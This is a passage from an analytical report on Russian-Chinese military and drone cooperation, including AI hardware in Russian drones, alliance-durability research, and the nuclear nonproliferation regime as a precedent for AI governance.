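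Maggard believes the Russian documents sped up Norinco's work, but he concedes that his evidence is mainly the resemblance between the weapons. Norinco had the first set of documents for about ten years before it showed either drone, so its own engineers must have done a good deal of work in that time. The documents concerned how to launch a drone. Nothing in Yurchenko's account of the shipments suggests that they covered the software that would let a swarm coordinate itself, which is the part that would count as military AI.

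The testing records are easier to interpret. At least nine times between 2022 and 2024, Russia's Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute tested Chinese scale-model aircraft in its wind tunnels and returned them to Norinco with the results. Russia is selling a service that gives Norinco data on its own designs but not the ability to produce such data itself.

The academic papers deal more directly with AI. Russian and Chinese researchers published 86 joint papers on drones and other unmanned systems between 2022 and 2026, about 17 a year. Between 2009 and 2021 they published 36, about three a year. Evgeny Neretin, a department head at the Moscow Aviation Institute, wrote several papers with researchers tied to Chinese defence laboratories, which also funded the work. These papers' subjects include algorithms for autonomous drone combat and, more recently, ways to keep several drones in formation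 while they track targets. In June 2025 the Chinese government approved a joint educational institute between the Moscow Aviation Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close military links.

The sixfold rise is hard to interpret without knowing how fast drone research grew elsewhere in the same years. The war made drones a popular subject, and sanctions left Russian scientists with fewer Western partners. Anyone can read the papers, so the personal contact probably matters more than the published results, as it did for the Chinese physicists at Dubna. In this case, a Chinese laboratory pays for that contact.

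### The secret forum

The Insider's *Shooting Starlink*, a joint investigation with Der Spiegel and Le Monde published in July 2026, draws on leaked papers from meetings that neither China nor Russia had announced. The Chinese-Russian forum on military-technical cooperation met in Guangzhou, China, in November 2023 and in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in December 2024. The papers include four Chinese slide presentations from Guangzhou and a protocol that the two sides signed in Moscow in June 2023. Together they cover space weapons, air and missile defence, attack drone swarms, armoured vehicles and military aviation.

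The most important presentation for AI came from Li Rong of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. China has 160 types of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, made by more than fifty companies, but it has hardly used any of them in battle. Li proposed that Russia share what it had learned at the front and that China contribute AI and mass production, so that the two could develop autonomous swarming munitions together.

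Another speaker, Chen Wang of a Chinese vehicle research institute, analysed Russian armoured vehicles destroyed in Ukraine as the basis for a new joint design with AI-driven defences and its own drones. Chen wrote notes complaining about sanctions on chips and raw materials, and suggesting that China supply chips and electronics while Russia provides the materials and components that Beijing struggles to buy.

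These are offers from one side. A Chinese researcher's slide shows what the speaker, who may not have had the authority to promise anything, hoped Russia would agree to. The Insider treats the V2U, a Russian drone with Chinese parts, as a result of the bargain, but a Russian company could equally have bought the parts on the open market. Chen's analysis of Russian losses does not prove that Russia handed over its records either, since thousands of photographs of wrecked Russian vehicles are public.

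The signed protocol is stronger evidence, but it concerns missile defence rather than AI. A Chinese delegation led by a colonel from the Central Military Commission spent nine days in Moscow and agreed with Russia's main air-defence company on the outline of a joint system against ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The Insider checked the names against flight records and found that nine of the sixteen Chinese officials had flown in on a single booking, and that the leading Russian negotiators had flown to Beijing at about the times set in the protocol. The closest the protocol comes to AI is a plan for joint research on automated control of missiles. The Insider says the Chinese left with an arms contract, but by its own account the contract talks were still to come. The papers do not show what happened to the project after 2023.

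The flight records support the protocol but do not confirm what the speakers at Guangzhou said or how Moscow replied. But the forum continued, and the organisers planned a sixth meeting in St Petersburg for the end of 2026. In Yekaterinburg, about eighty delegates had to hand back even the programme when they left, which suggests that both governments thought the contacts worth hiding.

### Russian vehicles, Chinese command systems

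The clearest example of military software in the relationship comes from a different leak, about 800 pages of contracts and related papers from a hacker group called Black Moon. *How Russia is Helping China Prepare to Seize Taiwan*, a 2025 study of the papers by the Royal United Services Institute in London, reports that Russia agreed in 2023 to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. The order included 59 armoured vehicles, several command vehicles, surveillance drones and parachute systems. The papers appear genuine, and the researchers verified some details independently, but they warn that someone may have altered or left out parts.

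The contracts required Russia to fit the armoured vehicles with Chinese communication and command systems. China wanted the vehicles to work with its other units, and the Chinese equipment was better. Using its own electronics also means China doesn't have to rely on Russian software in a war over Taiwan. In the 1950s, by contrast, Soviet specialists taught Chinese crews to use Soviet equipment as supplied. Maggard's study includes a case on command systems for airborne assault, involving a Russian and a Chinese company that also appear in the RUSI documents. Maggard also used leaked documents, so the two accounts may not be independent.

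RUSI thinks the training will probably be worth more to China than the vehicles. China already has comparable airborne equipment, but Russian paratroopers have combat experience that Chinese ones lack. Russian instructors are to teach drivers and crews in Russia and then run exercises for the whole battalion in China. Russia is also to provide the documents for a maintenance centre in China, which would let Chinese companies build and modernise the equipment. If RUSI is right, China expects to copy the hardware and to learn from Russian experience, as it did from the Soviet missile instructors of 1958.

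China has also trained Russian soldiers. The Insider cites a Der Spiegel report that at least 200 Russian drone operators trained at six sites in China. In June 2026 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the EU had verified reports that China had trained hundreds of Russian soldiers. This is awkward for China, which calls itself neutral. The training gives Chinese instructors a chance to hear from soldiers who use drones in battle. The Insider also reports that individual Chinese observers have appeared with Russian units near the front.

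China therefore probably has access to Russian combat experience. Getting combat data that can train AI is a further step. A target-recognition system needs many recordings labeled with what they show, and observers' notes and operators' stories are of little use to it. Li's proposal is evidence that a Chinese military researcher wanted Russia to share what it had learned, but nobody has published an agreement to hand over recordings.

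### AI in Russian drones

The V2U, an autonomous drone, is the best-documented case of foreign AI hardware in a Russian weapon. According to Ukrainian intelligence documents cited by The Insider, it uses Chinese AI modules, laser sensors, batteries and storage drives. In August 2026, BlackSeaNews' *РФ использует беспилотники, наводимые с помощью систем ИИ* relayed a New York Times report that Russia had begun using fully autonomous attack drones whose AI runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Both accounts can be true of the same kind of drone, since Ukrainian intelligence identified the V2U's computer in 2025 as a Chinese board built around an Nvidia processor.

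The part that does the AI computing is an American design, which Washington does not want Russia to have. But Russia gets it through a Chinese manufacturer, so it needs China's tolerance even for American technology. Beijing could probably make such purchases harder by policing its exporters. The Soviet Union never had to consider this kind of channel, because nobody could buy enrichment machines commercially.

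Russian developers seem to have done much of the rest themselves. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article, describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. Dubow says Russia developed the drone despite being weak in AI generally. It is doubtful that this was the first such drone, since UN experts described a possible case in Libya in 2020. Recognising a target from the air takes a much smaller model than conversation does, so a country can be far behind in language models and still build a drone like this.

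Russians also use AI from companies that would rather not supply them, which requires no help from a friendly government. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the American company Anthropic that Russian operators were giving whole espionage and weapons tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Chinese language models are harder to trace than chips. A Russian engineer can download an open-weight model from a Chinese company without a contract or a customs record, so the download would not appear in the sources used for the C4ADS study. If Russian forces run such models, the evidence will probably come from captured equipment, a defector or a leak. Beijing could also truthfully say that it had supplied no weapon.

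Chinese help with ordinary drone production is more direct. In February 2026, the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2026) judged that there was little evidence of open joint development of advanced weapons, except for the Garpiya-3, an attack and surveillance drone. Reuters had reported that Chinese drone experts worked on it with the Russian arms maker Kupol, first in China and then at Kupol's base in Izhevsk. The leaked forum papers and the C4ADS report came out later, but most of the new evidence concerns secret or indirect cooperation, so the army's judgement about open development is still fairly accurate.

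NTD's *Chinese Drone Experts Aiding Sanctioned Russian Weapons Maker*, which relays the same Reuters reporting, adds that the drone's engine is Chinese and that its data-processing system appeared to be as well. It is unclear from the reports whether that system contains any AI. Kupol does the final assembly, and its shipments went through a Russian trading company, TSK Vektor, which is also one of Maggard's case studies.

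### From Iran to Russia, and on to North Korea

The Shahed-136 is a cheap Iranian attack drone that flies to a fixed location and explodes. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022. That November, Iran's foreign minister admitted that Tehran had supplied drones, but said it had sent only a small number and had done so before the war began. The basic model needs no AI, but it is relevant because Russia acquired the ability to make it, which is a larger step than buying it.

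Leaked papers describe a deal between Russia and Iran, worth about $1.75 billion, for 6,000 drones that Russia would make at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Russian workers would first assemble Iranian kits and later switch to Russian parts. Russia seems to have paid partly in gold. By the summer of 2025, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russian plants were carrying out about 90 per cent of the production stages. Russian engineers had also changed the design, so Iran was no longer the best source of the drone.

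China had reached a similar point with the R-2 missile by the end of 1960. By 2025 Iran had little leverage over Moscow, because a cutoff that would have hurt Russia badly in 2023 would now have done little harm. Iran got money, but the Russian Su-35 fighters it wanted had not visibly arrived by mid-2025. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Moscow condemned the attacks and sent no forces.

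The evidence for North Korea is weaker. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in June 2025 that Russia had agreed to help Pyongyang start making Shahed-type drones. North Korea had sent Russia troops and artillery shells, so it had a strong claim to Russian help. BlackSeaNews' *Китай за сприяння Росії розробив дрони, які можна запускати з ракетних установок* (2026) links to its September 2026 report that Russia was using North Korean workers, presented as students, to build drones. Such workers may be the main channel for sharing knowledge, since people who spend a year on a production line can take home what they learned even if Russia never ships a factory. No public evidence so far shows how many drones, if any, North Korea produces this way.

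Chinese companies have joined the same chain. NTD relays reports of a letter about a Chinese-Russian project for a new drone, probably modelled on the Iranian Shahed-107. In August 2026 BlackSeaNews carried a Wall Street Journal report that China had helped Russia make its Shaheds more dangerous. If the letter is genuine, an Iranian design has reached a project in which Iran may have no part. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan spread European uranium enrichment technology in much the same way, but drone designs spread faster because a buyer needs no rare material to use them.

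### Where the partners hold back

Maggard writes that Beijing "appears" to limit cooperation on advanced conventional weapons when the work does not serve China's own technological ambitions. His explanation is that China needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia. He words the claim cautiously because refusals are harder to detect in trade data than shipments, but the pattern of Chinese help is consistent with his view. Much of what reaches Russia consists of components, machines or materials that exporters can describe as civilian, and RUSI also finds that China has tried to keep its open defence cooperation with Moscow small. Der Spiegel's account of the C4ADS study, as summarised by BlackSeaNews, stresses continuing distrust and technological rivalry.

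Russia has long been reluctant to share military technology with China, although it sold China a good deal of it after the Cold War. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, credits Russia with supplying much of China's air-defence system, anti-ship missiles and military aircraft engines between 2001 and 2010. Russian officials feared that China would copy what it bought. Because Russia had already exported air-defence systems, The Insider's statement that it had long reserved them for its own use needs qualifying. The new step in the Moscow protocol was to design one with China. Pavel Luzin of the Saratoga Foundation, an American research group, told The Insider that Moscow had never wanted to share this technology, which he called "the holy of holies".

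Moscow's need for Chinese goods is the most likely reason for the change. Luzin says that even weapons marked as Russian contain Chinese components if they have electronics. RUSI suggests that Moscow also wants China to depend on Russian raw materials and arms factories after an invasion of Taiwan splits the world economy. That is speculative, since it assumes both an invasion and a Russian plan to benefit from it. Russia's dependence on Chinese parts is enough to explain the sharing, much as Khrushchev's need for Mao's support explains the agreement of 1957.

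Russia and China hold back on AI mostly by insisting on their own systems and keeping their own data. Russia wants its own foundation models, China puts its own command systems into the vehicles it buys, and their joint pilot in federated learning keeps each institution's data in-house. None of these choices is hostile, and a cautious government might make them even with a close ally, but together they leave each country in control of its most useful AI assets.

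The papers that The Insider describes contain many offers and no refusals, perhaps because speakers at a forum on cooperation do not usually list what their governments will withhold. Moscow's refusal to deliver the teaching model stayed secret for four years, until Beijing revealed it during a quarrel.

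## How long do partnerships between authoritarian states last?

The Soviet Union and China cooperated closely for about ten and a half years, from the treaty of February 1950 to the departure of the last nuclear specialists in August 1960. That is roughly normal for an alliance. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) covers 304 alliances that pairs of states formed between 1816 and 1989, and the ones that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average. The average would be higher if it included the 27 alliances still in force in 2001, when the data stop. The comparison also depends on what counts as an ending, because the Sino-Soviet treaty formally ran its full thirty years and lapsed in 1980, eleven years after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border.

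Only 7 per cent of the alliances linked two democracies, and another 29 per cent included one, so the average mostly reflects partnerships between undemocratic governments.

### Do democracies keep their promises better?

A partner broke the terms or left early in 105 of the 304 alliances. In another 75, the partners replaced the alliance with one that had different obligations. Most of the rest ended because the alliance had served its purpose or a member had lost its independence. Leeds and Savun estimate that the risk of a violation was 55 per cent lower when the members were democracies.

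Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between democracies had lasted longer than other alliances. William Reed confirmed this result in 1997 with a different statistical method. Gaubatz argued that democratic values and institutions should make commitments easier to keep, contrary to an old argument that democracies make poor allies because voters change their minds and replace their leaders.

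Changes of leader may explain part of the difference. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that when a new leader relied on different groups at home from the previous one, undemocratic states were more likely to break an alliance, while the change mattered little in democracies. Democratic governments can also bind their successors. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes 2012) explains that a defence pact commits later governments to close military cooperation, while a promise to consult leaves them freer to decide.

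Other scholars dispute that democracies make more reliable allies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that shifting majorities could make democracies less reliable, and found that democracies were less likely to fight beside their allies. Gibler and Nieman's *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* found democracies no more reliable than other states after also modelling how states develop. The conditions that allow a state to become democratic may also help it to keep its promises. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a version of their argument for general readers, cites Poland, which raised its military budget by 60 per cent despite President Biden's pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory.

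These scholars were partly measuring different things. Gaubatz and Reed looked at how long alliances lasted, while Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether allies joined a war. *Measuring alliance reliability*, Storm's 2023 review for Norway's defence research institute, shows that estimates of wartime reliability vary widely. Two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured their commitments only about a quarter of the time. Leeds and two colleagues later checked what each treaty required and found a rate of 74.5 per cent for the years up to 1945. Many treaties required only neutrality or consultation, or applied only to certain enemies. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann then extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of 50 per cent, with 41 per cent for defence pacts.

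Storm doubts even the later figures. They cover only alliances that faced a war, so an alliance that deterred every attack is left out. An ally also has to join the fighting to count as reliable. By this method the United States has kept none of its commitments since 1945, although most of its alliances have survived. Storm's example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when Washington supported Taiwan without going to war.

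The period studied matters as well. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) argue that democracies ally eagerly while they are rare, but that shared democracy binds them less as democracies become common. Democracies also make more modest promises, which are easier to keep. Between 1815 and 2003, their alliances with one another were more likely to provide for consultation instead of committing members to fight, and their defence pacts more often limited when members had to help.

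Alliances between democracies have probably lasted longer than those between authoritarian states, but it is doubtful how much of this is due to democracy. The statistics also do not show that authoritarian partnerships are bound to be short. Leeds and Savun found that a marked change in either partner's power since the signing raised the risk of any alliance ending early by 88 per cent, and a change in either partner's political institutions raised it by 53 per cent. Earlier work had found no clear effect from changes of regime, but it looked only at changes within five-year periods. A fall in the outside threat raised the risk by 62 per cent, though this result depended on how large a fall had to be to count.

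### The alliance of the 1950s and the partnership of 2026

| | Soviet Union and China, 1950s | Russia and China, 2026 | Effect on the chance of a break now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger partner | Soviet Union in nearly everything | China, except in nuclear weapons | Raises it slowly |
| Ideological leadership | Each party claimed to be the true communist one | No common doctrine to lead | Lowers it |
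| Border | Unsettled | Settled by treaty | Lowers it |
| Treaty | Duty to fight if Japan or its allies attacked | Duty to consult | Lowers it |
| Trade | China needed Soviet machinery | Russia needs Chinese electronics and machine tools | Lowers it on the Russian side |
| Personal rule | Mao and Khrushchev, who came to dislike each other | Xi and Putin, who are publicly cordial | Lowers it now, raises it at a succession |
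| Common adversary | United States | United States, with which each also bargains | Uncertain |

Leeds and Savun counted a change in power when a partner's share of world capabilities moved by more than 10 per cent. China has grown far more than that since it signed a friendship treaty with Russia in 2001. Baev (2026), in *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership*, reports that China made 91 space launches in 2025 and Russia made 17, and writes that Russia's security elite finds the country's growing dependence on China deeply disturbing. Russia still has a clear lead in nuclear weapons. Bachg and Kroth (2025), in *The Illusion of Convergence*, put its stockpile at 4,309 warheads and China's at about 600, and expect China's to reach between 750 and 1,500 by 2035.

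Mao, then the weaker partner, led a rising country and expected to manage without Moscow one day. Putin, the weaker partner now, leads a declining country and is using Chinese components to fight a war, so a quarrel would hurt him far more than it hurt Mao. A break today might be more likely to begin in Beijing, if Chinese leaders decided that Russia was no longer worth the trouble it caused them with Europe and the United States.

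China and Russia no longer share an ideology to argue over, as they did in the dispute that made the split of 1960 so hard to repair. Both governments do fear losing power at home. *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, by IFES, an organisation that supports elections abroad, cites research suggesting that autocrats are less likely to join alliances against foreign states but often expect their allies' help against threats at home. *Security ties between autocracies* (Mokry, 2026) compared China's ties with ten authoritarian states from 2019 to 2024. China cooperated deeply on regime security with only Russia, Iran and Vietnam, and has extradition treaties with all three. It is hard to imagine a Russian defence minister urging Chinese officials to get rid of Xi, as Malinovsky urged them to get rid of Mao in 1964.

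Russia and China settled their border in agreements between 1991 and 2004 and finished marking it in 2008. But Mumladze, in *Moscow brandishes threats, Beijing clings to caution*, sees signs of Russian vulnerability in China's interest in a container port in Russia's Far East and in the Chinese use of Haishenwai, an old name for Vladivostok. Neither amounts to a territorial claim, and China could hardly build the port without Russian consent.

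The 2001 treaty requires China and Russia to consult if either faces a threat, but it doesn't require either to fight. China therefore has no duty to join the war in Ukraine, and Russia has none to join a war over Taiwan, so being drawn into a partner's war is less of a worry than it was for Khrushchev in 1958. Formal promises are also a poor guide to actual cooperation. China's only alliance treaty is with North Korea, yet Mokry found recorded diplomatic and military contacts between them in just one of the six years studied.

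Mokry reports that about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics and nearly 70 per cent of its imported machine tools came from China in 2023. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with promises of non-military cooperation were 62 per cent less likely to end in a violation, which suggests these ties may help the partnership last. But the Sino-Soviet alliance failed even though the Soviet Union had lent China money and built its steelworks. Economic ties restrain a government only if it cares about losing them, and in July 1960 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet engineers China depended on and got nothing in return. Today Russia has strong reasons to care, but China has fewer because its trade with the West is worth more to it than its trade with Russia.

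Xi and Putin are both in their seventies, and neither has named a successor. The finding by Leeds and colleagues suggests that a new leader with different supporters would endanger the partnership. Contacts at lower levels could limit the damage. Mokry found that China's ties with Russia involved a wider range of people, including defence attachés, members of parliament and think-tank experts, than its ties with any of the other nine states. However, Khrushchev recalled well over a thousand specialists in a few weeks without visible resistance from the ministries that had sent them, so such contacts may do little to restrain a determined leader.

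The common adversary is the hardest point to judge, because Russia and China want different things from the United States. Baev writes that Moscow is keen to resume nuclear arms talks with Washington, while Beijing rejects any limit on its own programme. In 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the ceilings of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, after its expiry in February 2026. Trump was more interested in drawing China into talks. The disagreement resembles the one over the test ban in 1959. Khrushchev could not easily agree to a ban and give China a bomb, but Putin does not face that choice, because China can now enlarge its arsenal mostly on its own.

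### A deepening structure or a limited bargain?

*The China-Russia Meta-Threat* (Walker, Matura and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, describes a steadily growing partnership between China and Russia. Walker argues that Western policymakers lacked imagination. Few people in 2016 would have predicted that China would sustain a Russian war in Europe, or that North Korea would provide about half of the artillery ammunition Russia fired there in late 2025. But Walker warns against exaggerating the alignment, since Russia and China responded weakly to American military interventions in Venezuela and Iran.

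Baev, writing for a research programme funded by the US European Command, finds no joint work between Russia and China on nuclear warheads or the missiles that carry them. Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a system that warns of missile attack. Mumladze treats this as a sign of growing cooperation, but Baev finds that it has produced little beyond a few joint exercises, and China's new radars do not resemble Russian ones. He concludes that nuclear cooperation has not increased since the start of 2025 and may have shrunk.

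Baev's own evidence includes an exception, since Russia's state nuclear company is involved in building and operating a Chinese reactor that can produce plutonium for weapons. The Soviet Union withdrew this kind of help in 1960, and Kroenig would probably class it as sensitive assistance. Baev also says that both countries prefer to rely on their own industries to modernise their deterrents. Four months after his paper appeared, The Insider published the 2023 protocol on a joint defence against ballistic missiles. The protocol may have produced no results, but it suggests that public sources miss some of the most sensitive work.

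Mokry's figures count against Mumladze's view that cooperation is strongest in public shows of force. Mokry multiplied the number of joint exercises by their length and found that China's score with Russia was 36 times its score with Iran, which ranked second. The score with Russia peaked in 2022 and then fell for two years, while Chinese industry became vital to Russia's war. Anyone who judged the partnership by its exercises would have thought it was weakening.

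Differences over nuclear doctrine are weaker evidence of a coming break. Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine. China says that it would never use them first, and in 2023 Xi reportedly warned Putin against using them. Bachg and Kroth argue that history, geography and institutions will keep the two countries' nuclear behaviour different even as their arsenals become more alike. Such differences need not cause a quarrel, as the United States and France are allies with different doctrines. Bachg and Kroth say that Russia's revised doctrine of late 2024 significantly lowered the threshold for nuclear use, while Baev calls the changes moderate and suspects that Xi's views influenced Putin's wording. If Baev is right, the disagreement led Russia to accommodate China.

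Spying is a clearer sign of distrust. In June 2025 the New York Times described a leaked planning document in which officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, called China "the enemy". They accused Chinese agents of recruiting Russian scientists and studying Russian operations in Ukraine. Reuters had reported in 2023 that Russian investigators suspected two specialists in hypersonic flight, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, of passing secrets to China. Russian courts jailed both for treason in 2024. Their colleagues said the material was not secret, and outsiders cannot tell who was right because the trials were closed.

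Similar worries led Moscow to tighten its secrecy rules a few months before the 1960 withdrawal. This time suspicion has not led to anything comparable, and Russian and Chinese researchers kept publishing joint papers on drones throughout the hypersonics cases. Partners can evidently spy on each other for years without ending their partnership, so the espionage cases are better evidence of what each side will withhold than of when the partnership will end.

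### Can outsiders split the partners?

Political scientists call a government's attempt to divide its adversaries a *wedge strategy*. The government can reward one adversary for distancing itself from the other, or put so much pressure on both that they quarrel over the burden.

American officials tried both conciliation and pressure to divide China from the Soviet Union. In 1949 Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, hoped that Mao would become independent of Moscow, as Tito had in Yugoslavia, and avoided committing the United States to defending Taiwan. The Korean War ended that policy. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred pressure. He told British and French leaders in December 1953 that a hard line would force China to ask Moscow for more than the Soviets could give. The historian John Lewis Gaddis later drew on such records to argue that the Eisenhower administration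 had deliberately tried to divide the alliance.

Much of what followed fits Dulles's reasoning. Under a Western embargo and American nuclear threats, China asked Moscow for more and more. Within a year of the Jinmen crisis, Khrushchev had withheld the teaching model of an atomic bomb.

The opposing view is that the partners split for their own reasons. Moscow increased its aid for three years after the heavy American pressure of 1954 and 1955. Khrushchev made his largest concession in 1957, when he owed Mao a political debt that American policy had not created. The quarrels over the radio station and the joint fleet were about Soviet conduct, and the argument about Stalin was older than the alliance.

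The internal causes seem stronger, but American policy also mattered, in a way Dulles's argument omits. In 1959 Washington was still hostile to China but was negotiating seriously with Moscow on a test ban, so Khrushchev had something to lose by arming Mao. The Soviet leadership gave the Geneva talks as its reason in the letter of June 1959. Timothy Crawford argued in 2011 that wedge strategies work better when they offer one opponent a concession than when they rely only on threats. The events of 1959 support this, although the United States went to Geneva mainly to limit nuclear testing, and the Soviet leaders' stated reason may not have been their main one.

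Pressure also helped persuade Mao to build nuclear weapons and made Soviet aid more valuable to him, drawbacks that Dulles did not publicize. By the time the alliance broke down, China had most of an enrichment plant.

Shortly before the 2024 election, Donald Trump said he would have to "un-unite" Russia and China. Commentators have called this a reverse Nixon, after the president who went to Beijing in 1972 to gain an advantage over Moscow. But Nixon was exploiting a split that already existed. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought three years earlier, and Mao feared a Soviet attack. Putin has not publicly expressed such a fear of China, and better relations with Washington would not quickly replace the electronics and machine tools Russia buys from China. He would also have to trust the next American president to keep the bargain.

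More pressure could reproduce the strain that Dulles wanted, by leading Russia to ask for more than China is willing to risk providing. Maggard's study of current arms cooperation suggests that China already limits what it provides, partly to protect its access to Western markets. The threat of losing that access gives Beijing a reason to hold back, but if the access were cut off entirely, China could share more with Russia without losing anything more. Outsiders who want to slow the spread of weapons therefore do better to leave some of that access in place.

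Governments under pressure can also try to divide opposing alliances. Baev thinks Putin made the New START offer to widen the gap between the United States and its European allies. Any American approach to Moscow that Europeans saw as a betrayal would help him do so.

### What a short partnership leaves behind

The Sino-Soviet alliance lasted about a decade, but one of its products, China's H-6 bomber, has served for more than six decades. The H-6 is based on the Soviet Tu-16, which Moscow licensed to China in the 1950s. An aircraft of this type dropped a Chinese nuclear bomb in May 1965, five years after the Soviet specialists left. Modernised H-6s now fly joint patrols with Russian bombers, Baev notes, and China is developing the successor by itself.

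If Russia and China ended their partnership now, China would keep more of the benefits. Much of what China sends, including electronics, engines and drone parts, is used up in the war, so Russia would soon run short. The machine tools would last longer, but they would eventually need Chinese spare parts. China could keep much of what it has received, such as weapons designs, test results from Russian wind tunnels, training documents and some knowledge of how Russian forces fight.

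Former partners also keep what they learned about each other's weaknesses, which is why Beijing worried after 1960 about what the Soviet engineers knew. Chinese companies supply components inside many Russian weapons, and Chinese researchers have studied how Russian armour failed in Ukraine. If the partnership ended badly, the Russian army would face a neighbour that knew its equipment unusually well.

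## What does the record suggest for AI governance modelled on nuclear nonproliferation?

The rules limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took shape in the 1960s, after the Soviet Union had broken with China, and American officials wanted them partly to stop China from getting the bomb. Several writers now propose similar rules for AI, with controls on chips, protection for model weights and international inspectors. The nuclear record supports these ideas best for AI's scarce equipment and least for its software. The nuclear rules also leave a gap for partners such as Russia and China, because they limit what states with the bomb can give to states without it but barely restrict what nuclear powers give each other.

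### The 1963 test ban

American officials saw a test ban as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because a government that cannot test a new bomb has trouble trusting it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show them still making this argument in 1978. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections and told Averell Harriman, President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, that he would allow none, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

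Harriman and the British negotiator settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other governments could detect such tests from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It left underground testing legal. The three governments signed it on 5 August. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that 116 countries eventually signed, but France and China never did. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months after the August signing and continued atmospheric tests until 1980.

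Harriman thought Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with Beijing. If most governments signed, China would stand almost alone in rejecting a treaty that was popular in poorer countries.

### Kennedy's approach to Moscow

Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show how hard his officials tried to get Soviet help. Kennedy had raised the subject with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961 and found him uninterested.

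In April 1963 the American service chiefs reported on ways to make China accept a test ban, including propaganda, sabotage, blockade and air attack. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, thought using open force was unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then ignore the treaty. But he thought that with Soviet cooperation, air strikes might make China comply quickly instead of starting a wider war.

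In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that they discuss the Chinese programme privately. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. A Pentagon official then drafted a scheme that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint air strikes. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the NATO force in return for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the European allies were too deeply involved.

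During the July talks, Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Some historians doubt that Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev would not discuss either option. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because those who lacked the bomb shouted loudest.

Although a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not have defended joint action against another socialist state to his own party. He had stopped arming China and would sign a treaty that embarrassed it, but he would not help an adversary coerce it. Governments that hope to use one partner against another should expect a similar limit.

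Washington then considered acting without Moscow, including by a commando raid from Taiwan, but did not attack. A State Department study by Robert Johnson had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, and arms control officials thought the Lanzhou plant was too small to make weapons-grade uranium when it was only months away from doing so. A strike planned on this information might have focused on the wrong site.

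### The 1968 treaty and the supplier groups

From August 1962 Moscow also responded well to American proposals for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Beijing protested bitterly. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy in October 1963 that such a treaty would make China's position "more difficult and delicate". The NATO missile force remained an obstacle to a treaty until Washington let the plan lapse in the mid-1960s.

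The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear power as a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Nuclear powers that join promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help states without nuclear weapons to make them. The other members promise not to acquire the bomb and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

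If the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bound the Soviet Union in 1957, the Soviets could not have promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and they could have supplied the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant only under inspection.

Governments still had to agree on which exports needed inspection, and a committee of supplier states began work on a list in 1971. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common export rules in 1978. The group could work because few countries made the equipment and because both superpowers preferred a common limit over competing for customers. It still failed to stop A. Q. Khan from buying parts from private firms.

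China, the state that the first rules were meant to restrain, did not join the treaty until March 1992, more than 27 years after its first test. As a recognised nuclear power, it did not have to give up any weapons. By then it had long been a supplier itself, having helped Pakistan, and it did not enter the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004.

| Part of the nuclear regime | What it needed to work | Nearest AI counterpart |
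|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Explosions that other states could detect from a distance | None for copying a model |
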